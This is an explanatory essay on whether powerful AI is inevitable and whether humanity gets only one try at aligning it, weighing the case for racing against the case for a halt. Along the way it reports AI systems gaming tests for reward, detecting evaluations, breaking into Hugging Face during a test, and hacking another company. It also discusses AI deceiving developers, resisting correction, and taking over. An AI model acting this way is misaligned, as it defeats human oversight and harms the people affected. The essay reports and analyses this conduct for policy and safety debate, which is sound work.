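# Is powerful AI inevitable, and is there only one chance to get it right?

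## What the claim says and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines that do work which otherwise takes human thought. Many people who write about it, fund it or make laws for it hold that AI will inevitably become the most powerful tool or weapon in the world, and that humanity has one chance to make it safe before someone deploys it. The view sounds like a single prediction, but it joins four statements:

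1. Inevitability: someone will build powerful AI, whatever anyone else does.
2. Decisive power: powerful AI will let its holder, or the AI itself, dominate everyone else.
3. Irreversibility: nobody will be able to correct a serious failure afterwards.
4. Rivalry: competitors will deploy powerful AI as soon as they can, so the work of making it safe has to come first.

### The terms

"Powerful AI" covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. For instance, a single AGI system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and repair its software as well as the staff do. Some definitions are stricter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) measures AGI against the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than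 the best humans in nearly every field. Such a system might out-argue the best trial lawyers and also design medicines that no chemist had thought of. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could be as far above people as people are above frogs or field mice.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in capability that occurs when AI systems improve AI systems. Suppose that engineers finish an AI that can design its own successor in twelve months, that the successor needs only six months for the next design, and that the time keeps halving. The total time, 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, never exceeds 24, so every later generation arrives within two years. This result depends on the halving. If the remaining problems get harder as fast as the designers get better, each generation takes as long as the last and there is no explosion. Rendall and colleagues write that this feedback loop could occur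 in software, in the quality of AI chips, and in the capacity to make those chips at scale.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder, human or AI, to dominate everyone else. A state would have one if its AI could locate and destroy a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, because the rival could no longer threaten to retaliate. The words "tool or weapon" fit this case, since a person or government wields the AI, but they fit badly if the AI escapes control and holds the advantage itself.

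Whether that happens depends on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. For example, if developers reward a system each time its code passes a set of tests, the system may learn to tamper with the tests. That is an alignment failure, even though nothing has broken and nobody has attacked the system. A subtler problem is that training rewards behaviour regardless of the goals behind it, so systems with quite different goals can behave identically in training, and the difference may not show until after deployment.

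The remaining two terms describe kinds of rivalry. A race is competition in which each actor speeds up because it fears that another will get there first. For example, a company might cut its safety testing from three months to one when it hears that a competitor is about to release a product. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to be safe make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. A government might build an AI to find the holes in its own computer networks. Its neighbour knows that the same AI can find holes in anybody's networks, so it builds one too. Fear is enough to cause this, even if neither government wants to dominate.

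### Four statements that can fail separately

Any one of the four statements could be false even if the other three were true.

Each part of the claim could be false while another part is true. Powerful AI would not be inevitable if only two companies could build it and one government could close both by law, even if the two were racing. If dozens of countries acquired the technology within the same few months and none came out on top, no one would gain decisive power, but copies of a faulty system could still spread through the internet until no one could delete them. The winner of a race might dominate the world and still be able to switch off its AI and retrain it after finding a fault, so a serious failure would be reversible. And a determined builder with a ten-year lead would have no rival close enough to hurry it, so it could go on testing for as long as it liked.

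The statements do support one another, all the same. An AI with decisive power could block attempts to correct it. A bigger prize makes rivals run harder, and the harder they run, the less likely it is that anyone can hold them all back. This matters for how much confidence the whole claim deserves. Someone who gives each statement an 80 per cent chance, and treats the four as unrelated, should give the combination 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. If the statements tend to be true together the figure rises, but it can never pass 80 per cent, because a conjunction is never likelier than its weakest part. (The percentages are for illustration only.)

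Even grim assumptions about AI do not make disaster inevitable. In a 2015 technical report, the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to human survival, supposed that AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, that its workings were opaque, that commercial and other pressures ensured its wide use, and that no fully adequate safety solution was ready. The institute judged that "potentially powerful and accessible" strategies for reducing the risk could still exist under these conditions.

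### From Good to Putin

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, made the core argument in the 1960s. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". Writers often quote that phrase without Good's condition. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* includes it, saying that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

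*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by saying that human survival depends on the "early construction" of such a machine. Good also guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading systems are neural networks. The 1965 argument does not involve a race or claim that somebody will build the machine regardless. Good added both ideas later. In a 1998 biographical note, written for an award ceremony but not read aloud there, Good wrote that "survival" should probably be changed to "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Barrat got the note from Good's long-time assistant.

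The "one chance" wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then the director of the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) quotes Good's passage in full, argues that superhuman AI would come soon after human-level AI, and criticizes the founders of the field for giving no serious thought to safety. The preface compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas, and says "we will only get one chance". Bostrom argues that the failure would be permanent because an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would be powerful enough to keep people from replacing it or changing its preferences. Bostrom argues separately for inevitability, using the technological completion conjecture, which holds that all important feasible technologies will be developed if scientific effort continues.

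Bostrom hedged the claim, writing only that it "looks like" there will be one chance. Others gradually dropped the hedge as they repeated the idea. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of the book, keeps the condition that the AI would resist changes to its goals. Thornhill (2016), interviewing Bostrom for the *Financial Times* in *Artificial intelligence*, mentions in passing, as fact and not as a quotation from Bostrom, that humankind "only has one chance to get it right".

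Two other famous warnings from those years were about how bad the outcome could be, not how many attempts people would get. Thornhill quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The physicist Max Tegmark came much closer to Bostrom's claim. In *Physicist Max Tegmark on the promise and pitfalls of artificial intelligence*, he told VentureBeat that people discovered fire, got it wrong many times and then invented the fire extinguisher, but should not want to learn about superhuman AI that way. In his 2018 TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he calls learning from mistakes "a lousy strategy" for nuclear weapons and AGI, and recommends getting things right the first time because that might be "the only time we'll get". The AI researcher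 Eliezer Yudkowsky has since built a fuller argument about the first critical try, meaning the first use of an AI that could permanently disempower humanity if it were misaligned.

*Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) summarises a talk in which the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris combined most parts of the claim. Harris derives the inevitability of superintelligence from the assumptions that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will go on improving their machines, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the peak. He argues that speed would give such a machine decisive power. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine as clever as a team of university researchers would do about 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week, and a six-month lead would amount to 500,000 years of work. Harris concludes that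 the contest is winner-take-all, and that governments that believe this may race to win it or attack whoever is about to.

The arithmetic is right, but both steps rest on large assumptions. The first assumes that people will keep improving their machines. Anyone who hopes to halt AI disputes this, so the argument establishes inevitability only for those who already accept it. In the second step, the million-fold figure applies to thinking. A lead in thinking becomes a lead in power only after someone has run the experiments and built the factories, and faster circuits don't speed up that work.

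Vladimir Putin then gave the claim its best-known slogan. On 1 September 2017 he held an open lesson for the start of the Russian school year, which more than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch online. He told them that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", as the Associated Press reported in *Putin* (2017). Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, credits the remark with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. The remark is purely a claim about decisive power, held by a country. Putin went on to call a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its know-how, which fits poorly with the slogan.

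### The same premises, opposite policies

Good's two verdicts, 33 years apart, are still the two main policies people draw from the claim. One is to build superintelligence first. If somebody will build it, the builder will dominate, and a bad first system would be permanent, then the most careful builder ought to hurry. The other is to stop everyone from building it. If nobody can correct a faulty first system, and a race makes a faulty one more likely, then no one should build it and states should restrain one another. A writer in The Spectator imagines the heads of AI companies telling themselves that someone else will build superintelligence if they don't, and concedes that this is a strong argument, but also reports the call by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for international action.

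The choice between these policies depends on two questions that the four statements don't cover: whether the first builder can align a superintelligence in the time a race allows, and whether governments can enforce a halt. Someone who thinks the builder can but governments can't will want to race, and someone who thinks the opposite will want a ban.

The two camps also mean different things by "inevitable". Advocates of a halt can accept only the weaker claim that someone will build powerful AI unless governments act together, because a treaty would be pointless if someone will build it whatever anyone does. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, make this sort of conditional forecast, expecting a century of technological progress in a decade if developers keep scaling AI up and nobody agrees to slow down. Bostrom's position has also been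 conditional. In the *Financial Times* interview, Bostrom said it would be a tragedy if superintelligence never came, and in Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, that a sane and united humanity would postpone it until it knew how to build it safely.

### Why governments now argue about it

The abilities of AI systems in late 2026 have made these questions practical. The leading systems work as agents, which take a goal, plan, run programs, check the results and continue without a person involved at each step. Rendall and colleagues report that coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, which is arguably an early stage of the feedback that Good described. Frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested, and they sometimes change their behaviour in response. Some knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. As an example,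 Rendall and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident, investigated by the evaluation group METR, in which agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Researchers disagree on how far current systems are from AGI. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it already exists.

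Official language in the United States now also treats AI as a race. In 2024, a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended that the government start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. President Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which resembles Putin's slogan. Rendall and colleagues take the prospect of decisive advantage just as seriously but argue against racing, because a state that races could lose, set off a war, or win and then lose control of what it had built. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is correct, the claim about rivalry is the one that American policy could most easily turn from false to true.

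People take three positions on the claim. Those who want to build powerful AI first accept all four statements and trust a careful leader more than a treaty. Advocates of stopping accept the statements about decisive power and irreversibility, but think governments can still refuse to let anyone build superintelligence. Others think the future is still open, and expect AI to spread slowly and widely enough for people to correct their mistakes.

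## The case for getting there first

Few of the people who want their own side to build powerful AI first think that a race is good in itself. They take it as given that somebody will build the technology, and in its strongest form their argument runs like this:

1. Refusing to build powerful AI doesn't prevent it. It only changes who holds it.
2. The holder matters, because powerful AI could let its holder dominate everyone else, and some holders would use it far worse than others.
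3. A lead gives its holder time to spend on safety before anyone catches up.
4. A lead also lets its holder set terms for everyone behind.
5. So the most responsible actor, or the most democratic one, should try to lead.

Suppose two laboratories are each a year away from finishing a dangerous system, and only one of them tests its work properly. If the careful laboratory closes, the careless one will still finish its system in a year, without proper testing. If the careful laboratory instead finishes in six months, it can use the remaining six to look for faults and press for rules that the careless laboratory would have to follow.

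### Aschenbrenner and the two-year lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the national-security version of this argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. According to a course page at Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him that April after he raised security concerns, and he later founded an investment fund focused on AI.

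According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects AGI to take over AI research and produce vastly superhuman systems about a year later. Those systems would do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much such a lead would matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

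At a century of progress per decade, each calendar year is worth ten ordinary years, so a two- or three-year lead in superintelligence would open a technological gap as wide as the one in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast. He expects the advantage to hold against nuclear weapons too, because the leader could find submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage the enemy's nuclear forces with tiny drones, and have robot factories build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. The Gulf War is good evidence that a gap of that size can decide a war. But the coalition had spent those decades building weapons and training crews, so the comparison, like Harris's arithmetic, holds only if factories keep pace with thinking.

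Aschenbrenner's "free world" is an alliance of democracies led by the United States. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, so his case for the alliance doesn't depend on democracies having better ones. He wants to protect the experimentation and error correction through which societies find the right values. A dictator with a robotic army and police force would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising, so a mistake about values could last forever.

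Aschenbrenner also warned against assuming that China would stay behind. In the previous decade it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and it could steal any algorithms it didn't invent itself. He wanted American laboratories to tighten their security at once, because a stolen copy of an AI that does AI research would eliminate their lead overnight.

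A lead matters for safety because the leader can give up part of it to make its systems safer. Aschenbrenner imagines pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that the systems are trustworthy, or moving a large share of computing power from capabilities to alignment. A six-month pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but a country only two months ahead would lose its lead, so it would probably not pause at all.

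Aschenbrenner calls an early safety treaty "fanciful" because, if a few months' lead is decisive, anyone who secretly breaks the treaty wins everything. He would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, while China would accept limits on who could have it and how they used it. He models this on the bargain that spread civilian nuclear technology in return for promises not to build bombs. He also takes seriously the danger of a desperate attack on the Western programme, which the offer would be meant to prevent.

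### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a similar idea to Congress. The "Manhattan Project-like program" is the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted to approve. They defined AGI as AI that would be at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". They asked Congress for money and multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX Rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

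Neither of these measures concerns safety. The commissioners wanted the same lead Aschenbrenner wanted, but they did not recommend using any of it to check what the winner has built.

### Why Amodei thinks nobody can stop

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he is taking part in the race to build powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the arrival of powerful AI an inevitable rite of passage. He describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," made up of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

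Amodei calls stopping, or even slowing down substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation, and that it was probably inevitable once someone invented the transistor. If one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian governments would carry on, because the technology is so valuable and nobody has a way to make them stop. Only the lack of enforcement counts against a treaty, since governments that could detect and punish violations could halt together however simple the technology was to build.

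Amodei instead proposes that democracies slow the autocracies down by refusing to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them. He thinks China is several years behind the United States in producing such chips in quantity, and he expects the decisive period to fall within those years. The delay would give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. It could last only a few years, since China will eventually make its own chips. Within the democracies, a common legal framework would restrain the race between companies.

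A coalition far enough ahead could also contain the autocracies and limit how they used AI. In an earlier essay, quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Amodei combines "robust military superiority" with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support the coalition.

Amodei worries more than Aschenbrenner about what the winner might do with AI. His list of those who might use it to seize power starts with the Chinese Communist Party, but democratic governments come second, and AI companies, including his own, are on it too. Repression used to need soldiers and officials, who sometimes refused orders, but AI could do their work for a handful of people. He would therefore arm democracies with AI but forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home.

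Amodei's demands on the industry grew during 2026. In January he wanted laws that made companies disclose their safety practices and test results. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three. Governments would be able to block a model's release, much as an aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft. In September, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the whole industry to slow down.

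### Trump's and Zuckerberg's versions

President Trump gave his answer a day later, while watching golf at his resort in Ireland. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead, and gave his slogan about winning as the reason. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he accepted some regulation without giving details, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" raising things that "won't happen". He also said that winning would help to deal with the risks. Amodei and Aschenbrenner value a lead because it lets the leader slow down, but Trump's case for a lead does not include slowing down.

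In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with Trump and says that a country can win in two ways. It can reach superintelligence first, or it can own the open-weight model, free for anyone to download and modify, that everybody else builds on. Leavy argues that China is ahead in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of its Qwen model in six months. Amodei's plan would hold American open models back because it requires an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, which is impossible once other people have copied it. This kind of lead differs from Aschenbrenner's because it gives a country influence over the people who use its models, but no extra months to test a system that its rivals can't yet build.

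Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had taken a third position on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. The essay presents a choice between superintelligence that a few institutions control and superintelligence as a tool for everybody. Zuckerberg supports the national race, and Rendall and colleagues quote him on the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But he doesn't want one careful company to win at home. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, quote him calling it "inherently problematic" to think that only "an extreme concentration of power" is safe, and take this as a challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic. The phrase "balance of power" occurs 23 times in the essay, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*.

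A balance of power guards against one company's ambition but does less about faulty AI. Amodei points out that AI companies train their models in similar ways, so the models could all fail in the same way and be no use as checks on one another. Zuckerberg's essay also came at an awkward time for Meta. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that one of Meta's own models had hacked another company a few days earlier.

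### Whose lead, and how long?

"We should get there first" means different things depending on who "we" are.

When a company makes this argument about other companies, it has to assume that it is more careful than they are and far enough ahead to act on that care. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark that others would build the technology nearly as fast. If competitors are three months behind, a company can delay for only three months before they catch up. Amodei seems to accept this, since he expects commercial competition to make safety work harder and considers legislation the only solution. His case for having a careful company in the lead therefore depends in practice on laws that also bind careless companies.

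When a democracy makes this argument about an autocracy, the lead could be much longer, perhaps years, if the chip controls hold and nobody steals the models. The argument also depends on the winning government not turning the technology on its citizens. Its AI must be aligned too, because if a superintelligence escapes human control, it makes little difference whether a democracy built it.

Companies and politicians also use the argument against regulators. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. Anyone who rejects safety rules on this ground has to believe that the lead is so short that complying would lose it, and that companies are safe enough without outside checks. But if the United States is two years ahead of China, it will still be ahead after three months of compulsory testing. If it is less than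 three months ahead, companies don't have time for much voluntary testing either, so the lead adds very little safety.

### Spending the lead

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down, and the reasons for hurrying will still apply then. The rival will still be frightening and may be closer than it looks. A president who has told the country that second place means subjugation will find it hard to defend a six-month pause. Amodei acknowledges a "genuine tension" between building AI carefully and staying ahead of authoritarian states. He also thinks the leader may be able to widen the gap, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Pausing would then mean giving up the fastest growth just when Aschenbrenner thinks a pause might be needed.

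A second difficulty is that the argument works only if rivals are close enough behind to make abstaining pointless, yet far enough behind to make the lead useful. A leader two months ahead of its nearest rival would delay the technology by two months if it gave up, and would have two months for safety work if it carried on. With a two-year lead, both figures are two years. A defender of racing can reply that the last months before the technology arrives are worth more, since researchers can then study the dangerous system itself, and that a leader who gives up also loses the chance to set terms. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the case for leading depend on what the leader does in those months.

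Aschenbrenner trusts the American-led coalition to use its lead responsibly. Amodei prefers laws that force companies to be careful and chip controls that give them time to do so. In January he wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected both. He blamed the money at stake, which could be trillions of dollars a year.

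## The case for stopping

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both assume that a careful leader with enough time could make superintelligence safe. People who want to stop everyone from building it think that nobody is close to knowing how, and that an extra six months or two years would not be enough. If development continues, some AI system will eventually be the first able to kill everyone or permanently take power from humanity. Until then, engineers can study only systems that lack that ability. If they have missed something important, they will find out through a failure that nobody can then fix. Supporters of stopping therefore conclude that engineers should not build such a system until they understand it well enough to expect success on the first attempt.

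### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this argument its best-known form in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In item 3, he argues that alignment must work on the "first critical try" at running an AI with a dangerous level of intelligence. He defines "dangerous" by what a system could do. For example, it could design microscopic machines, get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to assemble the first ones. Another example is an AI that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself on them. He thinks most of the danger comes from having no second attempt. He expects that if people could go back four years after each disaster and try again, they would find out within a century which ideas work.

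He would accept an AGI that carried out some powerful engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

In item 3, Yudkowsky also grants that researchers can first gather plenty of information from weaker systems, and in later items he explains why he expects that information to fall short. For instance, an AI might behave well only to mislead its developers, and a weak system might not be capable of this, so the problem would show up late. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know how late, but he guesses that about half of alignment problems would appear only after AIs had begun to deceive the people looking for them. Researchers could also try to provoke the late problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help, but only if they predicted the dangerous problems, produced them in a weak system and found cures that still worked in a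 strong one.

### Two space probes and a line of forts

Some critics took the "first critical try" to mean that experiments on earlier systems teach nothing. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, rejects that reading with three historical cases. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Because nobody could go and fix it, the engineers had built the lander to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update that changed how the battery discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which cut the radio link they needed to send a repair, and NASA never regained contact.

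AI developers also expect to retrain or switch off a system that misbehaves. Yudkowsky accepts that this lowers the risk, but a fault in the repair mechanism itself would leave engineers no better off than if they had none. A superintelligence could be harder to repair than the Viking 1 lander, because it might have a motive to cut the link to its operators. Still, NASA planned Viking 1 as a 90-day mission, and it lasted six years. Its eventual loss shows how a repair channel can fail, but isn't evidence that such channels usually do.

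The Mars Observer probe cost $813 million and launched almost eight years after it was approved. NASA lost contact with it 330 days into its flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months without gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the relevant physics thoroughly and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced those eleven months. Yudkowsky writes that all this knowledge helped, since the mission would otherwise have failed much sooner, but it wasn't enough to get the probe to Mars.

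A commenter on the essay generalized this point, arguing that even if people learn something about alignment before the critical try, they may not learn enough. Similarly, a painter may know that selling paintings brings in money without knowing whether this month's sales will cover the rent.

Yudkowsky's third case is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. He thinks they would easily have held in the First World War. The French left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they calculated that an invader would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army, protected by aircraft, got through quickly. Experience of the previous war had made the French confident about the wrong things, and France fell before it could use what it had learned to extend the line.

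France did recover, because allies who were still fighting liberated it four years later. The comparison with superintelligence therefore holds only if a failure would leave no outsiders able to reverse it. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction about Mars Observer, whose loss was final for the mission but not for humanity.

### Many small failures, one large one

AI developers fail, learn and recover all the time, but Yudkowsky argues that this does not mean they will get many tries at superintelligence. He calls that inference a "fallacy of composition", which means assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. He imagines a French official in 1929 reasoning that France will get lots of tries at fighting Germany because it will not fall when one soldier does. Similarly, a shoe company can redesign its shoes as often as it likes, but an ordinary start-up gets one chance to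 become a business before its money runs out.

Some arithmetic shows how good work on the parts can still produce a bad result overall. Suppose that a project contains 100 faults, any of which would be fatal if the engineers missed it, and that they have a 99 per cent chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, they will catch all 100 with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Their record would look excellent until the failure. (The numbers are invented, and real projects have some faults that do no harm.)

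Yudkowsky gives a similar answer to people who expect AI to improve gradually. He compares this to the German invasion of France, when battalions crossed the border one after another, but France could not work out what was wrong with its defences after the first one arrived and rebuild them before the next.

He also argues that safe experiments differ from the real situation because the AI in them cannot overpower people. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, since they can think about which sum is worth stealing. Similarly, an AI may behave well in a test because it has no better option, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks. This is a practical concern because frontier systems can often detect tests. Tests can still be useful, since researchers can also look for bad motives in other ways, such as by examining a system's internal workings.

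The historical cases can't show how likely failure is. Yudkowsky chose three failures, and other missions have reached Mars on their only launch, including Viking 1 itself. Several commenters on the essay argued that the real disagreement is about how much of what researchers learn from weaker AIs will carry over to stronger ones, and that analogies can't be used to determine this. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith, for instance, put more weight than Yudkowsky does on what people can learn from failures before the critical try.

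### Why a good engineer would refuse

Yudkowsky's argument for stopping needs three premises: that we have only one chance, that failure would kill everyone, and that nobody has a design that ought to work. The first is not enough by itself. Space agencies launch probes they can't retrieve, and few people think they should stop.

Yudkowsky explains the second by imagining an aerospace engineer who is asked to make a highly contagious virus that safely stops people from ageing. The engineer would refuse. NASA's careful procedures are meant to handle surprises in a design that should otherwise work for well-understood reasons. Nobody has such a design for the virus, so the procedures could not make it safe. Yudkowsky says the same of superintelligence, and adds that scientists understand ageing much better than they understand what goes on inside a language model. He compares AI developers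 to medieval alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but little idea why.

This premise matters more to the argument than any of the three cases. If researchers learned how to read an AI's goals reliably and to show that those goals survive an increase in ability, there would still be one chance, but taking it might be reasonable. Yudkowsky allows for this. In the 2022 list, he wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work in practice, but he objects to trying without one.

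He also does not accept that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. If nobody knows how to align any of them, he expects them to negotiate a settlement that leaves people out. This argument assumes that all of them are misaligned, so it has less force if some are aligned.

### Why winning a race would be worthless

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, has built this reasoning into a general case against the race. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. It concludes that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". MIRI's research leaders put the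 chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

MIRI argues that AI will pass the human level quickly, and cites AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human player in three days. Go suits this kind of learning unusually well, because a program can play itself millions of times and always find out who won. But the example shows that AI need not stop improving when it reaches human ability.

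Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made the case to the public in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a reply to Putin and Trump, since "anyone" includes the winner. The book tells a story in which an AI wipes out humanity, but they write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that it is not a prediction and that events could go many other ways. Their argument doesn't depend on the story being correct, just as someone can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without predicting the moves.

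The risk of disaster reduces the advantage of winning the race to superintelligence. Let *p* be the chance that the first superintelligence kills everyone, whoever builds it. Let *W* be the value to a country of winning if that doesn't happen, and *R* the value to it of a rival winning. Everyone loses equally in a disaster, so the advantage of being first is (1 − *p*) × (*W* − *R*). If *p* is 90 per cent, the advantage is a tenth of what it would be without the risk. If *p* is 10 per cent, most of the advantage remains, but the winner has taken a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone to get it.

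Many people who worry about AI hold views between these figures. *The Problem* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as suggesting a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion putting the existential threat at more than 50 per cent. A person can therefore oppose the race because such a gamble is unacceptable, without thinking that victory is worthless.

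Aschenbrenner and Amodei would disagree with MIRI about *p*, because they think it depends on who builds the system. If a careful builder cut the chance of disaster from 95 to 85 per cent, humanity's chance of survival would triple, from 5 to 15 per cent. Someone who was sure that superintelligence was coming might therefore prefer the careful builder, even on MIRI's gloomy assumptions. MIRI can answer that a 15 per cent chance of survival is terrible if a halt is possible.

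A halt would in one way be easier to keep if governments shared MIRI's view. Aschenbrenner worried that governments would cheat on an early treaty, but a government that expects a secretly built superintelligence to kill its own citizens has no reason to cheat. A government that thinks the danger is small still has a reason, so advocates of a halt want verification as well as promises.

### What a halt would involve

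In March 2023 Yudkowsky declined to sign an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. He wrote in TIME that a pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. A year earlier he had been pessimistic about stopping. His 2022 list warns that restraint by the leading developers only buys time unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. As an alternative, it describes a "pivotal act", in which the first group with an aligned AGI uses it to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. MIRI now wants governments to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AGI, and to act before anyone has an AGI.

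MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on governance assesses four possible paths for the risks of losing control of AI, misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. Governments could leave companies mostly alone, as they do now. The United States could run a national project to build powerful AI first. Countries could threaten to sabotage one another's AI programmes. MIRI considers the risk on these three paths unacceptable and favours the fourth, which it calls "Off Switch and Halt".

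MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* describes the off-switch as a system that would let governments halt advanced AI work. Governments would first identify the relevant developers and track the specialised hardware they use. They would then confine advanced work to a limited number of secure sites that inspectors could monitor, and agree in advance who could order a stop and how to carry it out. They would decide later whether to use the system to impose a halt. MIRI hopes that people who don't support a ban will still support the off-switch, since it would also help with smaller accidents. A separate difficulty is whether rival states could agree on such a system and check that the others were complying.

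Andrea Miotti, the founder and head of the campaign group ControlAI, wants superintelligence banned outright. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. His TIME article of 23 September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable failure that shows a larger danger. Waiting makes sense if the next failure will be survivable too, but Miotti thinks governments shouldn't count on that.

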